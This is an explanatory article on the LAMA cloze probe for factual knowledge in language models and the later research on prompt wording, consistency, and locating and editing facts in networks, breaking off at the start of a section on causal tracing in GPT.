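# The influence of the LAMA probe, co-authored by Sebastian Riedel, on research into what language models know

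## The LAMA test and what its authors claimed

LAMA (Language Model Analysis) is a test of factual knowledge in language models. Each item is a sentence with one word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___", and a model gets it right when it ranks the correct word first. Fabio Petroni, Tim Rocktäschel and colleagues, including Sebastian Riedel, introduced the test in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). Other researchers later reused its facts and sentence patterns, and much of the later work on what models know starts from the paper's notion of knowing.

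### Knowledge bases, language models and blanks

A knowledge base stores facts in a fixed form, usually as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Wikidata, the free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, works this way and gives each relation its own number, such as P19 for "place of birth" and P1376 for "capital of". A user can simply enter Dante and P19, and the database returns Florence, or nothing if the fact is missing. Building a knowledge base is harder, because someone has to decide beforehand which relations to include, and then people or specially trained software have to fill them in.

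A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of writing. It has no such table, and whatever it retains about Dante is stored somewhere in the numerical weights that training adjusts. For any position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. An autoregressive language model, such as GPT, predicts each token from the text before it, $p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$. A masked language model, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides, $p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, w_{i+1}, \dots, w_N)$.

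A cloze query is a sentence with a blank to fill. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of the field, traces the method to a 1953 paper by Taylor. BERT's training consists largely of filling such blanks. If BERT completes "Dante was born in" with "Florence", it supplies a fact as a knowledge base would, without anyone having to design a list of relations or enter the fact. This appealed to Petroni and colleagues, who pointed out that users can query a language model about any relation and that training one requires no human supervision.

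Seven people at Facebook AI Research and University College London (UCL) wrote the paper. Petroni is the first author in both versions, while Riedel is last on the preprint and third in the published conference proceedings. The last author in this field is often a senior researcher, but an author list is poor evidence of who thought of what, and the credit for LAMA is joint. Rocktäschel, the second author, did his doctorate in UCL's Machine Reading group under Riedel's supervision, according to the University of Oxford's page *Tim Rocktäschel*. Riedel was also the last author, with posts at both Facebook and UCL, of a follow-up by Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*. He and Petroni later worked with Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) on *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, which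 studies whether machine-written prompts carry over from one model to another. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) lists his affiliations as Google DeepMind and UCL.

### How the test works

The facts come from four sources. Google-RE supplies 5,527 facts about where and when people were born and where they died. T-REx supplies 34,039 Wikidata facts across 41 relations, each matched with Wikipedia text that probably expresses it. ConceptNet supplies 11,458 common-sense items, such as "Ravens can ___". For the last 305 items, the team reworded questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, by hand as cloze queries. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) note in *BEAR* that most later work used only the T-REx part.

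For each Wikidata relation, the team wrote one template, a sentence pattern with a slot for the subject and a slot for the object. The template for P1376, the "capital of" relation, is "[X] is the capital of [Y]". To test the triple (Paris, capital-of, France), the tester gives the model "Paris is the capital of ____", and the model assigns probabilities to the words that could fill the blank. The model gets no training on the task and sees no worked examples.

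The object a model predicts must be a single token, because producing longer answers means choosing search settings that, in the team's view, would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. Every model also ranks only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the tested models share. Ranking the right word first is harder with a larger vocabulary, and ELMo's had about 800,000 tokens while BERT's had about 30,000.

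The restrictions make the comparison fair but narrow the test. Wiland and colleagues found that a single-token rule excludes 32% of the names of 194 United Nations member countries for one version of BERT and 27% for another. The remaining words tend to be common ones, which are easier to predict. In *KAMEL*, Kalo and Fichtel (2022) built a test with 234 relations and answers of any length. The later autoregressive models they tried reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 52.9% on LAMA but 17.6% on the new test. Their test also differs in other ways, such as including numbers and questions with several answers, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the single-token rule.

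Scoring uses precision at *k*, or P@k. A fact scores 1 if the correct object is among the model's top *k* tokens and 0 otherwise. For a relation $r$ with a set of facts $F_r$,

$$P@k(r) = \frac{1}{|F_r|} \sum_{f \in F_r} \mathbf{1}[\text{rank of the correct object of } f \le k],$$

and the T-REx score is the plain average over the 41 relations, so a relation with few facts weighs as much as one with a thousand. The headline figure is P@1, where only the first-ranked token counts. Behind it stands the paper's definition of knowledge: a model knows a fact if it successfully predicts the hidden object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. The definition concerns behaviour only. How the model arrived at the word does not enter into it.

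### The results

BERT-large, the bigger of the two BERT models in the study, scored 32.3% on T-REx. The team set two other figures beside it.

One baseline came from relation extraction, the standard way of building a knowledge base from text. A trained program read sentences that probably stated the test facts and extracted triples from them. It scored 6.1% when it had to match names by itself. The team then gave it an oracle for entity linking, which supplied the right names once the program had found the right relation in a sentence. With this very generous help, the program scored 33.8%. BERT-large, which received no sentences, came within two points of that higher score.

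The other figure, 22.0%, came from a frequency baseline, which always returns the objects that occur most often for the relation in the test data, whatever the subject of the query. Of the six language models in the study, only the two BERT models beat it. The best of the other four, Transformer-XL, scored 18.3%.

Results vary widely around the average, depending on the type of relation. In a one-to-one relation, such as countries and their capitals, each subject has its own object. In a many-to-one relation, such as people and their native languages, many subjects share an object. In a many-to-many relation, such as countries that share borders, each side can have several partners.

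| Type of relation | Relations | Facts | Frequency baseline | Relation extraction with oracle | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 937 | 1.8% | 10.0% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9% | 33.8% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0% | 36.7% | 24.3% |
| All of T-REx | 41 | 34,039 | 22.0% | 33.8% | 32.3% |

BERT-large does very well on the two one-to-one relations, which concern capitals, and scores close to the frequency baseline on sixteen others. Without the two capital relations, it averages 30.1% over the remaining 39, compared with 35.0% for relation extraction and 23.1% for the baseline. The claim that BERT is competitive with relation extraction still holds, but it is noticeably weaker without the capitals.

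Some of the weakness on many-to-many relations may come from the scoring. Wiland and colleagues say that LAMA counts Denmark as wrong for the query "Germany shares a border with ___", where the expected answer is Poland. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* describes removing other valid objects from the candidates before ranking, but this only works for objects listed in the data. In one of the paper's sample outputs, for a query about which country Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with, BERT-large ranked India slightly ahead of the expected answer, Uganda, although Kenya has relations with both.

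On the SQuAD questions, the team compared BERT-large with DrQA, a system that searches Wikipedia for relevant paragraphs and then runs a reader trained on SQuAD over them. DrQA scored 37.5% at P@1 and BERT-large 17.4%. With ten guesses allowed, the gap narrowed to 63.5% against 57.1%, which the team called remarkably small. Ten guesses is a lenient standard, though, because BERT-large usually predicts words of the right type even when it is wrong. If the missing word is a well-known city, a list of ten well-known cities can easily include it.

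### One composer's birthplace

P@1 counts only whether the model's top-ranked token is correct, so it ignores a correct answer ranked second. In one example from the paper, the query is "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", and the correct answer is Florence. BERT-large's top five tokens, with their log probabilities, were Rome (−1.8), Florence (−1.8), Naples (−1.9), Milan (−2.4) and Bologna (−2.5).

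If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, −1.8 is a probability of about 17%. Rome's lead over Florence is too small to show in the printed values, which are rounded to one decimal, so it is at most about a tenth of that probability. That lead is enough for the item to score zero at P@1, the same score as if the model had answered "Oslo" and ranked Florence ten-thousandth. At P@2 the item would score one. By the paper's definition, read at P@1, BERT-large therefore does not know where Conti was born.

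BERT-large may not have known the answer for Conti. Naples scores almost as high as the two leaders, all five candidates are Italian cities, and a model that knew nothing about Conti could produce much the same list from his name. For "Adolphe Adam died in ___", by contrast, Paris gets −0.5, about 61%, and the runner-up London gets −3.5, about 3%. The model seems to have an answer for Adam, but for Conti it seems to have only narrowed the options to Italy. A score of zero or one can't record this difference. Across T-REx, BERT's top ten tokens included the correct object in around 60% of cases, nearly twice the P@1 figure, and some unknown share of the additional cases must be like Conti's.

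### Right answers for the wrong reasons

BERT-large scored 10.5% on Google-RE, compared with 7.6% for relation extraction, but Petroni and colleagues cautioned that this did not mean it had done better "for the right reasons". BERT was trained on Wikipedia, which contains the sentences behind those facts, and it might have learned only that certain names appear together. A model that had merely linked Dante with Florence would complete "Dante was born in ___" correctly, but it would also answer Florence for "Dante died in ___", although he died in Ravenna.

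The frequency baseline ignores the subject, so a model that clearly beats it must be using the subject's name. On Google-RE the baseline scored 4.4%, less than half of BERT-large's score, so a habit of naming popular birthplaces would not explain the result. But a learned association between two names also depends on the subject, so comparison with the baseline can't detect it. Ruling that out requires facts whose subject and object never appear together in the training text. LAMA can't provide them because its T-REx facts come matched with Wikipedia passages that probably state them.

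Riedel later worked on this problem with Yang and colleagues, who distinguish subject-object shortcuts, where the model has linked two names, from relation-object shortcuts, where it gives an answer that is common for that kind of question. They tested two-step questions, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and kept only those whose first name and final answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. By their analysis, 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts. Two-step questions are more open to shortcuts than LAMA's, so the figure does not apply to LAMA, but it gives some idea of how common such questions can be in a test that does not filter them out.

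### Is the score a lower bound?

The paper's best-known argument is that LAMA underestimates what models know. The team tried alternative templates and found that, for some relations, the wording changed how well the same model answered, so a model may miss a fact under one wording and supply it under another. They concluded that a LAMA score is a lower bound on the model's knowledge, and defended the use of a single template by analogy with ordinary knowledge bases. If a database stores a relation as "works-for" and the user asks for "is-working-for", the database returns nothing and its accuracy is zero, even though it contains the fact.

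Later researchers mostly accepted this. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) repeats that the score "can only be regarded as a *lower bound*", since a relation can usually be expressed in more than one way. Recent systems show a similar gap. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models which write out their reasoning before answering recover facts that they miss when answering directly, even on one-step questions with nothing to work out. Most of the gain comes from first recalling related facts.

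A model can score higher by reading the answer in text supplied with the query, rather than by recalling more of what it has stored. When Petroni, Lewis and colleagues put a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph beside each query, BERT-large rose from 32.3% to 43.1% on T-REx, and most of the gain came from paragraphs that contained the answer. When the paragraph lacked the answer, it improved the output on 3.2% of questions and worsened it on 3.9%. In the same paper, they call it unlikely that a model with a fixed number of parameters can store and retrieve facts reliably, a more skeptical view than the title of the 2019 paper suggested.

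The frequency baseline makes trouble for the lower bound itself. The argument considers only the facts a model misses, and says nothing about the ones it gets right by luck. Suppose a model has stored a share $\kappa$ of the facts, the template draws out a share $\rho$ of those, and the model gets a further share $g$ of all queries right without having stored the fact. Its score is then

$$S = \kappa\rho + g,$$

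which stays below $\kappa$ only if $g \le \kappa(1-\rho)$, that is, only if the lucky hits are no more numerous than the stored facts that the template fails to reach. The frequency baseline has stored no fact about any particular subject, so $\kappa$ is zero, and it scores 22.0%.

For some relations, a model can easily be right by luck. Wiland and colleagues found that Antarctica is the right answer to 72% of LAMA's queries about which continent a place is on, because the sample of Wikidata entries includes many obscure polar islands. The sample outputs in the 2019 paper include "Bailey Peninsula is located in ___", which BERT-large correctly completed with Antarctica. That answer doesn't show whether the model had any information about Bailey Peninsula.

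The baseline's score doesn't show that 22 of BERT-large's 32 points were guesses, because the baseline uses LAMA's own answer counts, which BERT never saw, and the two may be right about different facts. The team found that P@1 rose with the number of times the object occurs in the training text, but found no such link for the subject. Either a model that favors common answers or one that learns common objects better would produce that pattern.

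The paper's definition avoids the difficulty because it counts every correct completion as knowledge, including lucky ones. The lower bound then holds, but it is a bound on what some wording can extract. Readers who take it as a bound on stored facts are assuming that $g$ is small.

Petroni and colleagues made an early measurement of how much wording matters. For up to 100 facts per relation, they took ten Wikipedia sentences that state the fact, hid the object in each, and recorded where each model ranked it. Rankings from the BERT models and the larger ELMo varied least between sentences, but these models were also the most likely to have been trained on those sentences. They listed the effect of different templates among the things they still wanted to quantify.

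## Studies that change the wording of the question

LAMA uses one handwritten template for each relation, and Petroni and colleagues expected other wordings to bring out facts that the template missed. Other groups soon looked for those wordings, and their scores rose quickly. Researchers then disagreed about whether the higher scores came from facts stored in the model or from answers the new prompts had picked up some other way.

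### Searching for better prompts

A prompt here is the text around the subject and the blank. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, produced candidate prompts in two ways. They took Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words connecting the two. They also translated prompts into German and back, which can turn "shares a border with" into "adjoins". They tested the candidates on Wikidata facts that are not in LAMA and kept the prompts that produced the most correct answers. They called the collection LPAQA.

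The best single prompts raised the accuracy of BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, on LAMA's T-REx facts from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 39.6%. BERT-large rose from 32.3% to 39.4% with single prompts and to 43.9% with a combination. Very small edits could matter, such as changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the prompt for the position an athlete plays, which added 23.2 points.

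Jiang and colleagues interpreted the gains as a tighter lower bound on what BERT knows. They also computed accuracy separately for each possible answer and averaged the results. French is the correct answer to more than half of LAMA's native-language queries, but on this second measure it counts no more than any other language. The accuracy of a baseline that always gives the most common answer falls from 22.0% to 2.2%. BERT-base's gain from combined prompts falls from 8.5 points to 3.8, so a good part of the improvement was on common answers.

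In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) dropped the requirement that a prompt make sense to a reader. Their query consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens that all facts of the relation share, and the blank. The search for trigger tokens starts from placeholders and replaces them one at a time. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues thank Riedel, among others, for feedback.

Testing every word in the vocabulary in every position would take far too many runs of the model, so the method estimates the effect of each swap first. A token enters the model as a vector, called its embedding. The gradient of the correct answer's log probability with respect to that vector gives the direction in which a small change would raise the probability fastest. Replacing the current embedding $\mathbf{e}_j$ with the embedding $\mathbf{e}_w$ of another token $w$ changes the log probability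 by roughly $(\mathbf{e}_w - \mathbf{e}_j)^{\top}\nabla$. The part with $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the same for every candidate, so the method drops it and keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest remaining value:

$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in \mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k}\left[\mathbf{e}_w^{\top}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_j} \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}})\right],$$

where $y$ is the correct object and $\mathcal{V}$ the vocabulary. It then runs the model on these $k$ candidates and keeps the best one. The search used up to 1,000 facts per relation, again with no overlap with LAMA.

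One of the resulting queries is "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ___", where the blank stands for the kind of music Overton played. With seven trigger tokens, BERT-base scored 43.3%. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

### What a trained prompt can learn

Both methods choose prompts by their success on training facts. A training set of a thousand birthplaces shows which cities come up most often, so a search can find a prompt that pushes the model towards those cities, whoever the subject is. Shin and colleagues saw this risk and barred proper nouns and training answers from the trigger tokens. They noted that the prompts still often just made the most common answer more likely when the training data was unbalanced.

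Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, built a stronger search, OptiPrompt, which replaces the trigger tokens with freely adjustable vectors that need not match any word. It brought BERT-base to 48.6%, 6.4 points above the 42.2% they measured for AutoPrompt. They then asked whether BERT really held that many more facts.

For their first control, they fitted two simple statistical models, rather than a language model, to AutoPrompt's training facts and tested them on LAMA. Always choosing the most common training answer scored 17.3%. A Naive Bayes classifier, which also links words in the subject's name to answers, scored 24.6%. It reached 62.0% on the manufacturer relation because it had learned, for example, that things with "BMW" in their names are made by BMW.

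In the second control, they searched for prompts for a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. This network has not been trained on any text, so any correct answer must come from the training facts through the prompt. AutoPrompt scored zero, but OptiPrompt still found prompts that produced correct answers, most of which were the most common answer for the relation. When the team randomized only the input embeddings, both methods got some facts right.

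The team then split LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if Naive Bayes or either of two randomized BERT models predicted it after being trained directly on the training facts, and as hard otherwise.

| Facts put to BERT-base | LAMA template | LPAQA, single prompt | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
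| All | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt gains 26.7 points over the handwritten templates on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its advantage comes from facts whose answers could have been drawn from the training facts alone. Its prompt for the relation "position held" contains the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", and BERT completes it with "bishop" for every subject in LAMA. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the hard facts is more impressive and suggests that it does retrieve something from BERT that the templates miss.

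Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the division between easy and hard facts is rough. A cleverer method might predict some of the hard facts from the training data, and BERT may have stored many of the easy ones. Individual answers give mixed evidence. Only OptiPrompt led BERT to answer that Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo. But when asked which continent Snowdon is on, BERT answered Antarctica with both OptiPrompt and AutoPrompt, and Europe with the LPAQA prompt.

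### Bias in handwritten prompts

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that handwritten templates have their own bias. They built a second test, WIKI-UNI, which uses LAMA's 41 relations but makes every answer in a relation correct equally often. With LAMA's templates, BERT-large scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

BERT gave much the same mix of answers on both tests. Its five most frequent answers for a relation covered 57.9% of the LAMA queries and 52.2% of the WIKI-UNI queries, although the five most frequent correct answers cover only 7.8% of WIKI-UNI. The team then hid the subject as well, so BERT saw only "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, its answer distribution without a subject correlated above 0.6 with its distribution for real subjects. They call this "guided guessing", in which the prompt sets the likely answers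 and the subject moderately influences the choice.

They also found that prompts scored higher on LAMA the more closely the model's answers with the subject removed matched LAMA's answer distribution. For the relation "work location", the mined prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.3%, while the handwritten "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%. Because the mined prompt is about where someone was born, its higher score is poor evidence that BERT knows where people worked.

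Cao and colleagues conclude that earlier scores mainly reflect the fit between prompt and dataset, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. A correlation between two distributions compares how often each answer appears, not whether each person is matched with the right answer. Giving the same answer every time would score about 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so BERT's 16.5% must depend on the subject in some way, even if only through cues in the name. The drop from 30.4% may also have occurred because WIKI-UNI gives rare answers more weight, since Petroni and colleagues had already found that BERT does worse on objects that are rare in its training text.

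### The lower bound after prompt training

Researchers searched for better prompts to raise $\rho$ in the LAMA score formula $S = \kappa\rho + g$, where $\rho$ is the share of stored facts that the prompt draws out. The controls show that this search also raises $g$, the correct answers that don't come from stored facts. The network with random weights has stored no facts, so its whole score is $g$. A higher score from a trained prompt is therefore not necessarily a tighter lower bound on stored facts.

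Under the 2019 definition, a model knows a fact if it fills the blank correctly. By that definition, even a network with random weights knows some facts when given trained prompts, because the prompts carry information from the facts used to train them. Handwritten templates mostly avoid this leak, although the model still tends to give common answers. For trained prompts, the gain on facts that the controls can't predict is still useful evidence of better recall. In Zhong and colleagues' test, this gain was at most 8.7 points.

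### Asking the same thing several ways

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a model gives the same answer to different wordings of the same question, rather than looking for the best wording. Their resource, ParaRel, has 328 paraphrased templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. They started from LAMA's templates, added the LPAQA prompts that were correct paraphrases, took more from Wikipedia sentences, and wrote the rest themselves. When they asked graduate students whether pairs of templates meant the same, the students agreed in 95.5% of cases.

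They measured consistency on the 31 relations where each subject has one correct object. For a relation $r$ with facts $F_r$ and $n$ templates, it is the share of template pairs that lead to the same answer, averaged over the facts:

$$C(r) = \frac{1}{|F_r|}\sum_{f \in F_r} \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{o}_k(f) = \hat{o}_l(f)\right],$$

where $\hat{o}_k(f)$ is the model's answer to template $k$. Suppose that four wordings of the question about Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's birthplace bring the answers Rome, Rome, Rome and Florence. Four wordings make six pairs. The Rome answers match each other in three of them and Florence matches nothing, so consistency is 50%, although three quarters of the wordings agree. It would also be 50% if three wordings had brought Florence, the correct answer, and one Rome.

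| Model | Accuracy with LAMA's template | Consistency | Correct with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 23.1% | 100.0% | 23.1% |
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |

BERT-large's accuracy of 48.1% isn't comparable with its 32.3% on LAMA, even though the templates are the same. In LAMA the model ranks about 21,000 tokens, while in this study it chooses only among the objects that occur for the relation, such as the cities in the birthplace data. The team also dropped three poorly defined relations and every fact whose object was more than one token for any of the models they tested.

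A shorter list of answers makes the task easier and may make it a different kind of task. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, a model could fail by choosing a word of the wrong type, which can't happen when the list contains only words of the right type. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) recounts a related objection by Dufter and colleagues that a model may succeed on such a list just by picking the answer most similar to the subject, as one could with fixed word vectors.

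The first row of the table shows why consistency doesn't measure knowledge, since a program that ignores the subject and always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. BERT-large was also consistent but wrong when it gave Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three wordings in a row. Requiring a correct answer under every wording is a much stricter test, but it still counts lucky answers. BERT-large beats the constant answer by only 6.4 points on this test, and RoBERTa-large scores slightly below the constant answer.

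Elazar and colleagues also tried to make BERT-base more consistent by training it to give matching answers across different wordings. They did this on three relations, while continuing its usual training on predicting hidden words, and tested it on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts correct under every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Without the usual training, consistency reached 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

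Consistency was still related to accuracy. For facts that BERT-large got right under at least one wording, 65.2% of pairs matched, compared with 48.1% for facts it never got right.

At least one wording produced the correct answer for 65.7% of the facts, so estimates of what BERT-large knows range from 29.5% to 65.7%, depending on whether all wordings must succeed or only one. Work on newer language models distinguishes these two standards. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in any suitable context, and as known only if the model can answer questions about it across phrasings and in reverse, from object to subject. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested each fact with many prompts and found that models hold more facts than even the best single template reveals.

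### Newer models and stricter tests

The ParaRel scores above are for models from 2018 and 2019 and are a poor guide to current ones. In BEAR, Wiland and colleagues had each model score whole statements, so BERT can be compared with autoregressive models and names can have any number of tokens. For Uganda's capital, the model assigns a log-likelihood to "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and to the same sentence with other answers, such as Thimphu. The highest-scoring statement counts as the model's answer. Within each relation, every answer is correct equally often, and the team removed subjects that give the answer away, such as the Apple Watch for a question about its maker.

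BERT-large scored 19.9% on BEAR and Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, scored 66.9%, compared with 4.7% for random choice. The newer models also seemed less sensitive to the template. On the "capital of" relation, BERT-base's accuracy fell by about 80% when the wording changed from "The capital of [X] is [Y]" to one about a governmental seat, but the Llama 2 models showed no such drop. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure consistency, because a model can have the same average accuracy on two templates and still get different facts right with each.

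Stable answers can also come from rules of thumb. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 give stable answers even about people who don't exist. They filled ParaRel templates with names from a name generator and kept a prediction if it was among the model's top three answers for at least five paraphrases. This gave 9,224 query-and-answer pairs for Llama 2 13B. The model can't have stored facts about invented people, so it must have relied on cues such as a Korean-sounding name or an answer that the wording favors. A test of agreement between paraphrases would count these answers as confident knowledge.

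Saynova and colleagues therefore call an answer exact recall only if it is correct and stable across wordings, their filters find no cue in the name or prompt, and the subject has enough Wikipedia page views that the model has probably learned about it. They count answers that appear under only one wording as guesswork. Of 1,209 correct answers by GPT-2 XL from CounterFact, a dataset common in studies of where models store facts, they judged 510 likely to rest on heuristics. That number is approximate because the filters miss some cues and page views are only a proxy for what a model has read.

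For *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on Wikipedia, so they could count how often a fact's subject and object appeared in the same sentence. They then tested the models with BEAR. When the subject and object appeared together in at least 1,024 sentences, the models got 79% to 89% of the facts right. For rarer facts, they got 26% to 33% right. The curve fitted to the results gives about a 12% probability of a correct answer when the subject and object never appeared together, more than twice the rate of random choice. Christoph and colleagues say the models may have made educated guesses, and their own simple matching may have missed some facts in the text.

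Bad wording can also hide knowledge, as Petroni and colleagues argued. The multilingual version of LAMA translates templates and names separately, then joins them, which often breaks the grammar. In Russian, for instance, the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya gets a masculine form of "was born". Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, translated whole sentences by machine and gave them to Llama 2 7B. The share of correct first choices rose from 57.9% to 67.0% in Czech and from 51.2% to 58.6% in Russian, but stayed at about 70% in Croatian. Some of the apparent lack of knowledge in other languages therefore comes from badly worded questions.

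The most direct way to separate recall from guessing is to control whether the fact is in the model's training data. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text with chosen facts removed. If the model then gave a removed fact in Persian, the answer was either carried over from English or a guess. They tested 500 facts, with five Persian templates per relation and a choice of one right and four wrong answers.

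In the strictest version, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject, because deleting only sentences that contained both subject and object left traces of the fact behind. They also compared two sets of wrong answers, one random and one close to the truth. For an Iranian's birthplace, the close alternatives were other large Iranian cities. The model seemed to carry over far more knowledge with random alternatives than with close ones, since a Persian name rules out most foreign cities. Under the strictest conditions, a large majority of the facts it had learned in English did not carry over to Persian.

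## Studies that locate and edit facts inside the network

While studies of prompt wording judge a model by its answers, other researchers looked inside the network for the computation that produces them. If they could find the part of the network that holds a fact and change the answer by editing that part, they would have better evidence that the model stores the fact than a test score gives.

### Knowledge neurons

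BERT and GPT are transformers, networks built as a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. The MLP layer's first matrix sets the activations of a few thousand neurons, and each neuron then adds its own vector to the output in proportion to its activation. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 proposal by Geva and colleagues that this works like a memory, in which the first step recognizes a pattern in the text (the key) and the second supplies what goes with it (the value).

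Damai Dai and colleagues, at Peking University and Microsoft Research, asked in 2021 whether particular neurons hold particular facts. They kept LAMA's definition of knowing a fact and put ParaRel's paraphrased templates to BERT-base. They then scored every MLP neuron with a method called integrated gradients:

$$\text{Attr}\big(w_i^{(l)}\big) = \bar{w}_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x\big(\alpha\, \bar{w}_i^{(l)}\big)}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha.$$

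Here $\bar{w}_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ on the query $x$, and $P_x(\cdot)$ is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that activation. The integral adds up how strongly the probability responds as the activation rises from zero to $\bar{w}_i^{(l)}$. For a single neuron, the formula equals $P_x(\bar{w}_i^{(l)}) - P_x(0)$, which is how much the probability of the correct answer drops when the neuron is turned off.

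A neuron can score highly on one query because it responds to the subject's name or to particular wording. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues scored each neuron on all the paraphrases of a fact and kept the neurons that reached 20% of the top score on a large enough share of the paraphrases. According to Niu and colleagues, the required share starts at 70% and moves in steps of five percentage points until two to five neurons remain.

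The filter left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of about 37,000 in BERT-base. The procedure is set to leave about that many, so the figure is little evidence of how many neurons take part in recalling a fact. The test of the method is to change these neurons' activations. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. The decrease is relative, so a correct answer that starts at 60% would fall to about 43% and might still be the model's top answer.

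Dai and colleagues also tried knowledge editing, which means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact while its other answers stay the same. They took the vectors that a fact's neurons add to the output, subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer then ranked first in 34.4% of cases.

### Hubinger and Christiano on the first version

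The first version of the paper reported larger effects, a 37.03% fall and a 46.42% rise, according to Synced's *Microsoft & Peking U Researchers Identify ‘Knowledge Neurons’ in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). In May 2021, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger called that version "probably the most exciting machine learning paper I've read so far this year" in an AI Alignment Forum post also titled *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*.

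Hubinger found the editing result most striking, but thought erasure probably had the most concrete uses for safety. Dai and colleagues had found a few neurons shared by many facts about one relation, such as place of birth, and disabling them removed much of BERT's ability to answer questions about that relation. Hubinger thought that if this worked at scale, developers might delete knowledge of humans from a "microscope AI", a system that people study for what it has learned but do not allow to act. They might also make an agent myopic by deleting whatever it uses to model the future.

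Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the experiments supported much less than this. Removing the neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by only about 40%, so the model evidently still had a good deal of information about the fact. It also lowered the probability of other correct answers by 0.4%. Christiano considered even this large for the loss of about six neurons, since the network trains with a tenth of its neurons switched off at random. The neurons might therefore have many other functions. Christiano also doubted that the attribution method mattered, since a direct search for neurons whose removal hurts the answer would probably work as well. The formula supports this doubt, because for a single neuron it measures exactly how much removal lowers the answer's probability.

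Christiano was most skeptical about editing. He argued that adding the new answer's embedding to the vector of any active neuron should push the model towards that answer, whether or not the neuron stores the fact. The first version also offered only three examples. Hubinger conceded much of this, wrote "Perhaps I'm too trusting", and added a note to the post calling Christiano's view quite reasonable. He still thought finding even 40% of where a fact is stored was progress. Another commenter objected that the safety plan would need a complete list of what a model should not know.

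The later version of the paper answers some of this. The 34.4% success rate comes from a test on ten facts per relation, and the same edit to randomly chosen neurons never succeeded. But random neurons may hardly be active on the query, so the comparison doesn't show whether editing randomly chosen active neurons would also have worked. The later version also reports that erasing the place-of-birth neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 106.6% on that relation and by 1.1% on others. Erasing the work-location neurons had a larger effect on other relations, raising perplexity by 141.2% on work location and by 10.1% on the others.

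### Tracing a fact through GPT

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied autoregressive models and examined whole layers instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___".

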